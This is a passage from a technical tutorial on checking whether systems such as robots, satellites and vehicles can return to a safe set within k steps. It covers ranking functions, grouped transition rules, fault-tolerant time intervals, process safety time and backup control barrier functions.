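| 1 | (2, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0) | Ship one product to the empty store |
| 2 | (3, 0, 0) | Ship one product to each store |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | Produce and transport one product |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) | Ship one product, then produce and transport another |
| 4 and 5 | None | |
| 6 | (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) | Produce and transport two products, and ship one |

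At k = 5, the return set covers eight of the ten stock levels. The other two are (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), where one store holds all the stock. The return set covers both at k = 6, so k_min = 6.

The recovery path in the last row has only five steps. The sixth step is probably a purchase, because the model limits the order in which the company and its environment can act. That would explain why the stocked store needs two products instead of one. If so, the bound of 6 depends on the customer buying from the right store, and it doesn't guarantee that restocking takes at most six steps.

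The pause at k = 4 and k = 5 shows why the growth test must compare the full return sets. A test limited to states after a purchase or an accident would have found no growth at k = 4 and wrongly reported that no bound exists. But the full sets were still growing through states that follow a production, a transport or a shipment. The user can safely limit the comparison to a set that the system cannot leave, such as an inductive invariant.

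In Özkan and Würdemann's second example, a game, the system builds links between two locations and the environment deletes them. The system is safe when a two-link route exists in each direction. The smallest state that can occur has no links, so the algorithm only has to check whether the return set contains that state, which it first does at k = 13.

### Estimates when the reachable states are unknown

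Finding the smallest reachable states can be difficult, so Özkan and Würdemann also give a lower and an upper estimate of k_min. For the lower estimate, they find the smallest k that works for all states within n steps of the start. For the upper estimate, they also start from every state larger than the initial one, and find the smallest k that works for all states reachable from this larger set. An estimate is infinite if no k works for its states.

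If the upper and lower estimates agree, they give k_min exactly. A finite upper estimate proves that some return bound exists, and an infinite lower estimate proves that none does.

We can work out both estimates for the reserve example if "larger" means more reserve at the same distance. The lower estimate reaches 3 at n = 3, stays there up to n = 38, and becomes infinite at n = 39, when the satellite can first enter a lost state. The upper estimate is infinite from the start. A user who stopped at n = 10 would know only that k_min is at least 3, if it exists. If repairs used no reserve, both estimates would be 3 from n = 3 onwards, so k_min would be 3.

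No simple growth test shows when the lower estimate is final. Suppose a stock of 5 can always grow by 1, and a second rule needs at least 6 items and uses up 3. The smallest stock within 0, 1 and 2 steps of the start is 5, 5 and 3, so the minimum stays the same for one step and then falls. Return sets can't stay the same for a step and then change, because each one depends only on the set before it.

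If every rule has an exact inverse, as in Petri nets, the user can compute the upper estimate by running the rules backwards. The states reachable from the enlarged starting set are those that can get back to it under the reversed rules. The user can compute them in the same way as return sets, using the growth test to decide when to stop.

### Recoveries that take hundreds of steps

Some systems recover by a fixed proportion at each step. Suppose the distance x starts at 1,000, a state is safe when x ≤ 1, and each recovery step multiplies x by a factor c. After m steps the distance is 1,000 · cᵐ, so the return takes the smallest whole number m for which

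m ≥ ln 1,000 / −ln c

With c = 0.5, this is 10 steps. With c = 0.99, it is 688.

Unrolling works well for 10 steps, but for 688 steps the formula needs 688 copies of the transition rule under "for all". With two possible actions per step, there would be about 10²⁰⁷ sequences. The numbers also become unwieldy, since the exact final distance has more than 1,300 decimal places.

The growth test doesn't help much here either. If distances range up to 1,000, every increase in k adds states until k = 688, so the user would have to run the test hundreds of times.

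Rounding x to a whole number can make a slow recovery impossible in the model. At x = 50, the next value is 49.5, which rounds back to 50, so the model stays there. No whole-number distance above 1 reaches 1 in a single step, so the return set stops growing at k = 0. The test correctly shows that the rounded model can't recover, but the real system can.

### Ranking functions

A ranking function assigns a number to each state of the system. From any state outside the target, some available step lowers that number by at least a fixed amount. If the number is never negative, the system can lower it only a limited number of times.

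Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Inductive Reachability Witnesses*, use such measures to prove that a program can reach a set of target states. Their proof consists of a set of states W, a measure f that is at least 0 on W, and an amount ε > 0. For every state s in W that is not yet in the target S, the following must hold:

∃s′: T(s, s′) ∧ W(s′) ∧ f(s′) ≤ f(s) − ε

This condition contains one copy of the transition rule, however many steps the return takes. Each such step lowers the measure f by at least ε, so a state s can return within f(s)/ε steps.

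Asadi and colleagues only need W to contain one possible starting state, because they ask whether the program can reach the target at all. For recoverability, W must contain every reachable state. The system is then k-step recoverable, where k is M/ε rounded down and M is the largest value of f on W.

For the guarded robot, which moves away from its dock only when r ≥ 3, W can be the invariant d ≤ r, restricted to the ranges of d and r. The ranking function f = d works with ε = 1, because a repair is possible whenever d is above 0 and lowers d by 1. The largest d is 3, so k = 3 is enough. Each repair also lowers the reserve by 1, so f = r works too, but it gives the looser bound k = 20. A ranking function proves that a bound is sufficient but doesn't prove that it is the smallest.

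The choice of measure matters even more for the slow recovery with c = 0.99:

| Measure | Smallest fall per step | Bound on k |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 100 for each halving of x, with straight lines in between | 1 | 1,000 |
| ln x + 0.0101 | about 0.01005 | 688 |

The first bound is loose because it assumes every step is as small as the last ones, near x = 1. The second treats each halving separately. Between 500 and 1,000, each step lowers x by more than 5, so this halving takes at most 100 steps, as does each of the other nine. The third bound is exact, and the added 0.0101 keeps its measure from becoming negative on the last step. But that measure needs a logarithm, which linear arithmetic lacks, so the second measure may be the most practical.

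The fixed amount is essential. If S contained only x = 0, each step would still lower x, but by less and less, and the system would never reach S.

Asadi and colleagues prove that a suitable W, f and ε exist exactly when the target is reachable, though no algorithm can find them for every program. For programs with linear rules, they write f as a template with unknown coefficients, such as f = a·d + b·r + c, and use a similar template for W. They then apply Farkas' lemma. Under this lemma, a linear inequality follows from a satisfiable set of others exactly when it is a sum of non-negative multiples of them and a non-negative constant. Applying the lemma removes the state variables and leaves quadratic conditions on the coefficients, which they pass to a numerical solver. They report that their method beat every model checker in SV-COMP 2020, a competition for software verifiers, on linear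 benchmarks from the competition.

A ranking function can also prove that a system can return to the safe set when no single k works for every state. For the unlimited counter, f = x falls by 1 at each downward step, so the counter can return from any value. Since f has no largest value, the proof gives a separate bound for each state.

A state missing from W, however, is not necessarily lost. *Lattice-Theoretic Progress Measures and Coalgebraic Model Checking (with Appendices)* (2015) gives an example with a row of states and a target in the middle. A ranking function for the states on the right proves that they can reach the target, but leaves out those on the left, which can reach it too. To show that a state is lost, the user needs a trap. In the original reserve example, the ranking function f = d proves that the states with d ≤ r can recover, and the trap d > r proves that the rest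 cannot, so every state is classified without unrolling.

For a system with known probabilities, the measure only has to fall by ε per step on average. According to *Categorical Liveness Checking by Corecursive Algebras* (2017), the expected number of steps is at most the measure's starting value divided by ε. If each repair attempt succeeds half the time and an attempt is always possible, the distance falls by 0.5 per step on average, so the expected return time from distance 3 is at most 6 steps. This bound doesn't give a value for k, because any number of attempts in a row could fail.

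### Grouped steps

The other way to shorten the formula is to treat many steps as one. For pairs of steps, the rule is

T₂(s, s″) = ∃s′: T(s, s′) ∧ T(s′, s″)

Combining T₂ with itself gives a rule for four steps, and doubling the one-step rule six times gives a rule for 64. In the slow recovery, each group of 64 steps multiplies x by 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.526, which almost halves the distance. The return then takes 11 groups instead of 688 steps. Four groups are enough if their sizes can differ, since 688 = 512 + 128 + 32 + 16.

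Loop acceleration would put 0.99ᵐ into the formula, with m unknown, and Frohn and Giesl's tool discards shortcuts that contain such terms. A fixed group of 64 steps avoids this problem because 0.99⁶⁴ is a constant.

Grouping steps saves work only if the combined rule is simpler than 64 separate copies of the single-step rule. If each step multiplies x by either 0.99 or 0.98, 64 steps allow 2⁶⁴ sequences but only 65 results, because the order doesn't matter. In a less regular system, the combined rule may be as large as the copies it replaces.

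Transition Power Abstraction, described in USI's *TPA*, also covers an exponentially growing number of steps, but its combined rules may include moves that the real system can't make. These rules can therefore prove that recovery is impossible, but not that it is possible.

A grouped rule connects only the first and last states of each group, so it can hide what happens in between:

- **A visit to the safe set.** A satellite may drift through its assigned position at step 30 and be out again by step 64. The check sees no safe state and raises a false alarm, unless the model lets the satellite wait there until the group ends.
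- **A forbidden state.** The path may cross another satellite's orbit at step 30. The check then accepts a return that the designers ruled out.
- **A shortage.** A robot with 10 units of reserve may need 20 before it can recharge 30. If the rule records only the net gain of 10, both endpoints look fine, although the robot would stop halfway. A rule built by doubling avoids this error, because it keeps the conditions on every step.
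- **The exact length.** Eleven groups of 64 can take up to 704 steps, which matters if k is a deadline.

Before grouping steps, the modeller can add variables to the state to keep information that grouping would hide. One can record whether the path has visited S, and another whether it has entered a forbidden state. In the slow recovery, the distance falls at every step, so all the values within a group lie between those at its endpoints. The check then needs neither variable if none of the distances in that range are forbidden.

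## Choosing k and justifying the choice

Suppose the guarded robot works in a warehouse whose fire doors close 10 minutes after an alarm and cut off its dock. The control room needs up to 4 minutes to call the robot back, which leaves 6 minutes for the return. If each step of the model lasts one minute, the return bound should be k = 6. The check passes if the robot covers one unit per minute, because it is never more than 3 units from its dock.

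The bound k must be at least k_min, the smallest number of steps within which the system can guarantee a return to the safe set, which is 3 for this robot. The k steps must also end before the harm becomes permanent, and the fire doors limit k to at most 6. Any k from 3 to 6 meets both conditions. Checking k = 6 tests the actual requirement, and the difference between 6 and k_min is the number of steps to spare.

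Suppose the robot needs 3 minutes per unit. It can still return from everywhere, but the trip from distance 3 takes 9 minutes, so the check fails at k = 6. If the robot can turn round between units, the check passes at k = 9, but the robot might arrive 13 minutes after the alarm. The system is recoverable but too slow, and changing k can't fix that. The designers need a faster robot, a smaller working area, a quicker control room or doors that stay open longer.

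Using a single k for all states means comparing the slowest return with the tightest deadline, even if these belong to different states. If the doors near the far shelves stayed open for 20 minutes, a return from there that takes more than k steps might do no harm. The user can avoid such false alarms by giving each state s its own bound k(s) and checking that s lies in the return set for that bound.

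### How engineers find the tolerable time

Car makers use the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The FTTI is a cautious estimate of the tolerable time because it ends when harm becomes possible, which is usually before harm becomes permanent. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), the standard requires engineers to identify and divide up this interval but gives very little guidance on how.

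Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, calculated how quickly a backup must take over when a self-driving car's steering fails in a curve. After the failure, the wheels straighten and the car runs out of its lane. At 50 km/h in a curve with a radius of 88 m, this takes 0.74 seconds. They assumed the car needs 0.50 seconds to settle once the backup takes over, so the backup must take over within 0.24 seconds. Two wider expressway curves allowed 0.41 and 0.49 seconds, and they used the shortest time, 0.24 seconds, as their target.

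In a simulator, the car took 1.03 seconds to leave the lane in the same curve, which would leave 0.53 seconds for the takeover. The simple calculation gives a shorter time partly because it ignores the time the wheels take to straighten. The gap was largest in a tight bend at 20 km/h, where the calculation gave 0.59 seconds and the simulator 1.23. A test with a real car came close to the simulator's result. The calculated time was too short in all four curves, so a bound derived from it might reject a system that recovers in time but would not accept one that recovers too late.

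It can also be hard to say when the hazardous event begins. Jones and colleagues report that current practice relies on subjective judgement. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers inject a fault, measure the time until the score passes a threshold, and take the shortest time they find as the FTTI. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but others can see and dispute that choice.

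The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, use process safety time, which Texas Instruments describes as similar to the FTTI. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, citing the standard IEC 61508-2, defines it as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, measures it from a later moment, when the process reaches the trip point (the reading that triggers the safety function), because the time of the original failure may be impossible to determine. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) uses a separate name for the time after the trip point.

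The starting point can change k considerably. Suppose the level in a tank reaches the trip point 6 minutes after a valve sticks, and the tank overflows 10 minutes after the valve sticks. The process safety time is 10 minutes by EEMUA's definition but 4 minutes by Dearden's. If a user checks recovery from the trip point in one-minute steps but sets k = 10, the check allows 6 minutes too many.

A common rule of thumb is that a safety function should respond within half the process safety time. Dearden calls this rule "somewhat arbitrary" and calculates that the spare half, which allows for equipment slowing with age, covers a slowdown of 10% of the original response time per year for ten years. He suggests allowing 2% per year for valves in clean service. Suppose a valve responds in 8 seconds when new and the process safety time is 12 seconds. The valve breaks the 50% rule, but at 2% per year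 it would respond in 9.6 seconds after ten years, which is still within the process safety time. In one-second steps, its k_min would rise from 8 to 10, so the check should use the transition rule for the worn valve.

### From clock time to steps

If T is the time left for the return and Δ is the length of a step, the largest tolerable bound is

k = ⌊T/Δ⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means "rounded down". The time the system needs has to be rounded up instead. For the steering failure in the 88 m curve, this gives:

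| Step length | Steps until the car leaves its lane | Steps to settle | Steps left for the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 ms | 74 | 50 | 24 |
| 5 ms | 148 | 100 | 48 |

With 100 ms steps, rounding reduces the time for the takeover from 240 to 200 ms. Rounding can even change whether the check passes. At the pedestrian crossing, where the check failed at t = 4 and passed at t = 5, the car needs about 0.42 seconds of full braking. If the tolerable time were 0.48 seconds, the check would fail with steps of 0.1 seconds, because only 4 steps fit and the car needs 5, but it would pass with steps of 0.05 seconds, because 9 fit and the car needs 9.

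Halving the time step doubles both k and the exploration depth needed to reach the same moment, which can greatly increase the solving time. In one of the car-following scenarios, each extra tick multiplied the solving time by about 15. At that rate, going from 4 ticks to 8 would multiply it by about 50,000.

The transition rule has to change along with the step length. If the user halves the robot's step to 30 seconds but keeps the old rule, the robot in the model drives twice as fast as the real one. In a correct version, each move takes two steps and the fire doors allow k = 12. k_min more than doubles, from 3 to 7, if the robot has to finish a move before it can turn round. The command may arrive when the robot is halfway from distance 2 to distance 3, and the robot then needs one step to finish the move and six to return, which takes 3.5 minutes. The one-minute model missed the extra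 half minute because it only included the robot's position at the end of each move. With even shorter steps, the worst case approaches 4 minutes, which is still within the 6 available.

The safe set may also depend on the length of a step. In the car-following scenario, the risk levels depend on the sampling interval, so a shorter interval moves the boundary of "safer" closer to the leading car. Nigam and Talcott note that a shorter interval also lets the monitor detect a change in risk sooner but requires it to run faster.

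If steps in a model last different amounts of time, a limit on the number of steps doesn't limit the time. The modeller can then add a clock to the state and require the system to return to the safe set before the clock reaches the deadline.

### Delay before anyone acts

Engineers divide the FTTI in much the same way as the fire-door example divides its 10 minutes. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the time to detect a fault and the time to reach a safe state must together be shorter than the FTTI. If the deadline is D steps and m steps pass before anyone acts, the requirement is

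m + k ≤ D

With D = 10 and m = 4, this leaves k = 6.

The robot may keep moving during the delay. It could be one step from home when the alarm sounds but at distance 3 when the command arrives. A check over all reachable states covers this, because the state at the end of the delay is also reachable. If the user checks only the states in which an alarm can sound, the formula needs m extra steps between the alarm and the return. The moves in these steps must be universally quantified ("for all"), because nobody is steering the robot home yet.

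The check does not count the control room's delay. With k = 10, it would accept a robot that takes 10 minutes to return and so arrives 4 minutes after the doors close. With k = 6, the guarded robot passes even if the control room takes 8 minutes to react, although a return from distance 3 would then end a minute too late. The user therefore needs separate evidence of how long the delay can be. The longest delay that still lets this robot return in time is D − k_min, or 7 minutes.

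*Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which reports fault tests for an automated car, found that detection can take longer when an anomaly develops gradually into a hazard. A value of m measured only with sudden faults may therefore be too small for slow drift, which recoverability checks are often meant to find.

Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, put the deadline into their formulas. They checked a BMW driving system that has a main and a backup channel and must switch to a working backup mode within 200 ms of a failure. For some failures, the formula requires the backup mode to be active at every step from five steps before the deadline to five steps after it. Checking the later steps shows whether the system has settled or is still switching back and forth.

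In this system, some failures count only after several missed signals, so that a brief glitch does not trigger a switch. The published code sets this number to three, and the formula for these failures starts counting steps after the third missed signal. If each missed signal takes one step, the five-step margin ensures that a system that passes the check has its backup mode active two steps before the deadline, measured from the original failure. Without the margin, the system could pass while switching three steps too late.

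Schmid and colleagues chose the search depth separately, based on when the system settles. They found one flaw: when a communication line recovered at a particular moment, it left two operating modes active at once.

### Weaker grounds for k

A user may choose the largest k for which the solver can finish the check. A pass is sufficient if k steps fit within the deadline, regardless of how k was chosen. A failure is less useful if the deadline allows more than k steps, because the system may still return in time.

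A round number such as k = 10 also gives a true result about the model, but it has no connection to harm. If 10 steps turn out to be too many, the user must rerun the check. As with the 50% rule, it helps to work out what would have to be true for the number to be right.

The longest recovery seen in tests is evidence about the real system, but it can be above or below k_min. If the guarded robot paused twice on its way back from distance 2, it would take 4 steps to recover, although k_min is 3. If every test started from distance 1 and had no pauses, the longest recovery would be 1 step. Tests can help estimate how often recoveries are slow. If none of 300 randomly chosen recoveries takes more than 4 steps, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of recoveries under the same conditions do. There could still be a rare state from which the system takes much longer to return or never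 returns.

Test times also help check the model. If the real robot returns from a state faster than the shortest path in the model, the model is missing a transition or gives too long a duration for one. These tests don't show how soon the robot must return to the safe set.

### How control engineers choose a horizon

Control engineers make a similar choice when they decide how far ahead a controller should look. A control barrier function measures how far a system is inside its safe region, and the controller must limit how fast this measure falls near the boundary. Such a function is hard to find when brakes and motors have limited strength. Backup control barrier functions therefore add a backup controller and a backup set, a region in which the backup controller can keep the system forever. The main controller may act only while the backup controller could still bring the system to the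 backup set within time T without leaving the safe region.

The states that pass this test form a set much like Rₖ, except that T replaces k and a fixed controller replaces the free choice of path. Van Wijk, Lee and colleagues explain in *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) that this set equals the backup set when T = 0 and grows as T increases.

Suppose a cart moves towards a wall at up to 4 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². The backup set contains the states in which the cart has stopped before the wall. Full braking from a speed of v takes v seconds, so T = 2 covers only speeds up to 2 m/s. T = 4 covers every state from which the cart has room to stop, and a longer horizon adds no more states. If the backup controller brakes at half strength, the cart needs up to 8 seconds and twice as much room to stop, or 16 m instead of 8 m at 4 m/s. No value of T can recover the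 states from which only harder braking would stop the cart in time. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), which applies the method to obstacles hidden from view, also notes that the choice of backup controller affects the size of the set.

These methods don't need to show that k is short enough for the system to return before harm occurs, because the system has to stay in the safe region throughout the return. A short horizon makes the controller too cautious but not unsafe, because the system can stay in the backup set afterwards. Computation is the main limit on a longer horizon. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) uses a finite horizon because infinite ones are numerically intractable, and relies on a set the system can stay in after the horizon ends. Van Wijk and colleagues test the path at a finite number of moments and assume that these are close enough together,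 so a longer horizon requires more of them.

With moving obstacles, a longer horizon also requires predictions further into the future, which are usually less certain. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) compares each moment of the backup path with where the obstacles will be at that time, and adds a condition that ensures the system can continue safely after the horizon ends.

Engineers can also enlarge the set of recoverable states without lengthening the horizon. Van Wijk and colleagues use one controller to reach the backup set and another to stay there, so the first can be more aggressive. Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, enlarge the backup set in advance by calculating which states can safely reach the original one in a limited time. Engineers using SMT solvers can do the same by replacing S with the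 return set Rₐ for some number of steps a. A return to Rₐ within k steps then guarantees a return to S within a + k steps, so the deadline must allow for all a + k steps.

In model predictive control, a controller plans N steps ahead, carries out the first step and then makes a new plan. Engineers often require each plan to end in a set where the system can stay. This doesn't make N a deadline, because the controller could find a valid N-step return every time and keep postponing it. To meet a deadline of N steps, the controller has to plan one step fewer each time. A recoverability check has the same gap, since it shows only that the system can return within k steps.

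### What to report

A report on k should give k_min and the deadline, with the reasons for each, so that readers can see whether the system is fast enough and by how much. It should also give the results at k − 1 and k + 1. If either differs from the result at k, a one-step error in the deadline could change the conclusion.

The share of tested states in Rₖ as k grows shows whether many states or only a few take many steps to return. This share doesn't reflect how often the system is in each state, so 99% coverage doesn't mean that recovery is 99% likely. For a system with infinitely many states, the user can list the smallest or simplest states still outside Rₖ at each k.

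For the guarded robot, such a report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Starts at (0, 20); moves away from its dock only when r ≥ 3 |
| Safe set | d = 0 |
| Step length | 1 minute |
| Deadline | 10 steps after the alarm, when the fire doors close |
| Delay | Up to 4 steps, until the control room calls the robot back |
| Return bound | k = 10 − 4 = 6 |
| States tested | All 78 reachable states, at any depth, using the invariant d ≤ r |
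| Result at k = 6 | Pass |
| Results at k = 5 and k = 7 | Pass at both |
| Minimal return bound | k_min = 3; the check fails at k = 2, for example at (3, 20) |
| Time left over | 3 steps |
| States covered | 21 (27%) at k = 0, 41 (53%) at k = 1, 60 (77%) at k = 2, 78 (100%) at k = 3 |

The report should also show how k_min changes when uncertain parts of the model vary. In the table below, "none" means that no return bound works.

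| Change to the model | k_min | Result at k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The starting reserve is any other number from 3 up | 3 | Pass |
| The working area extends to distance 4, with the same guard | None | Fail |
| The working area extends to distance 4, and the guard requires r ≥ 4 | 4 | Pass |
| Each unit takes 2 minutes, and the robot can turn round halfway | 6 | Pass, with no time left over |
| Each unit takes 2 minutes, and the robot must finish each move | 7 | Fail |
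| Each unit of the way back uses 2 units of reserve | None | Fail |

The spare time does not protect against the last change. The robot would need 6 units of reserve to return from distance 3, but the guard lets it go that far with less. If the engineers are unsure how much reserve a return uses, they should either measure it before refining the deadline or raise the guard to r ≥ 6.
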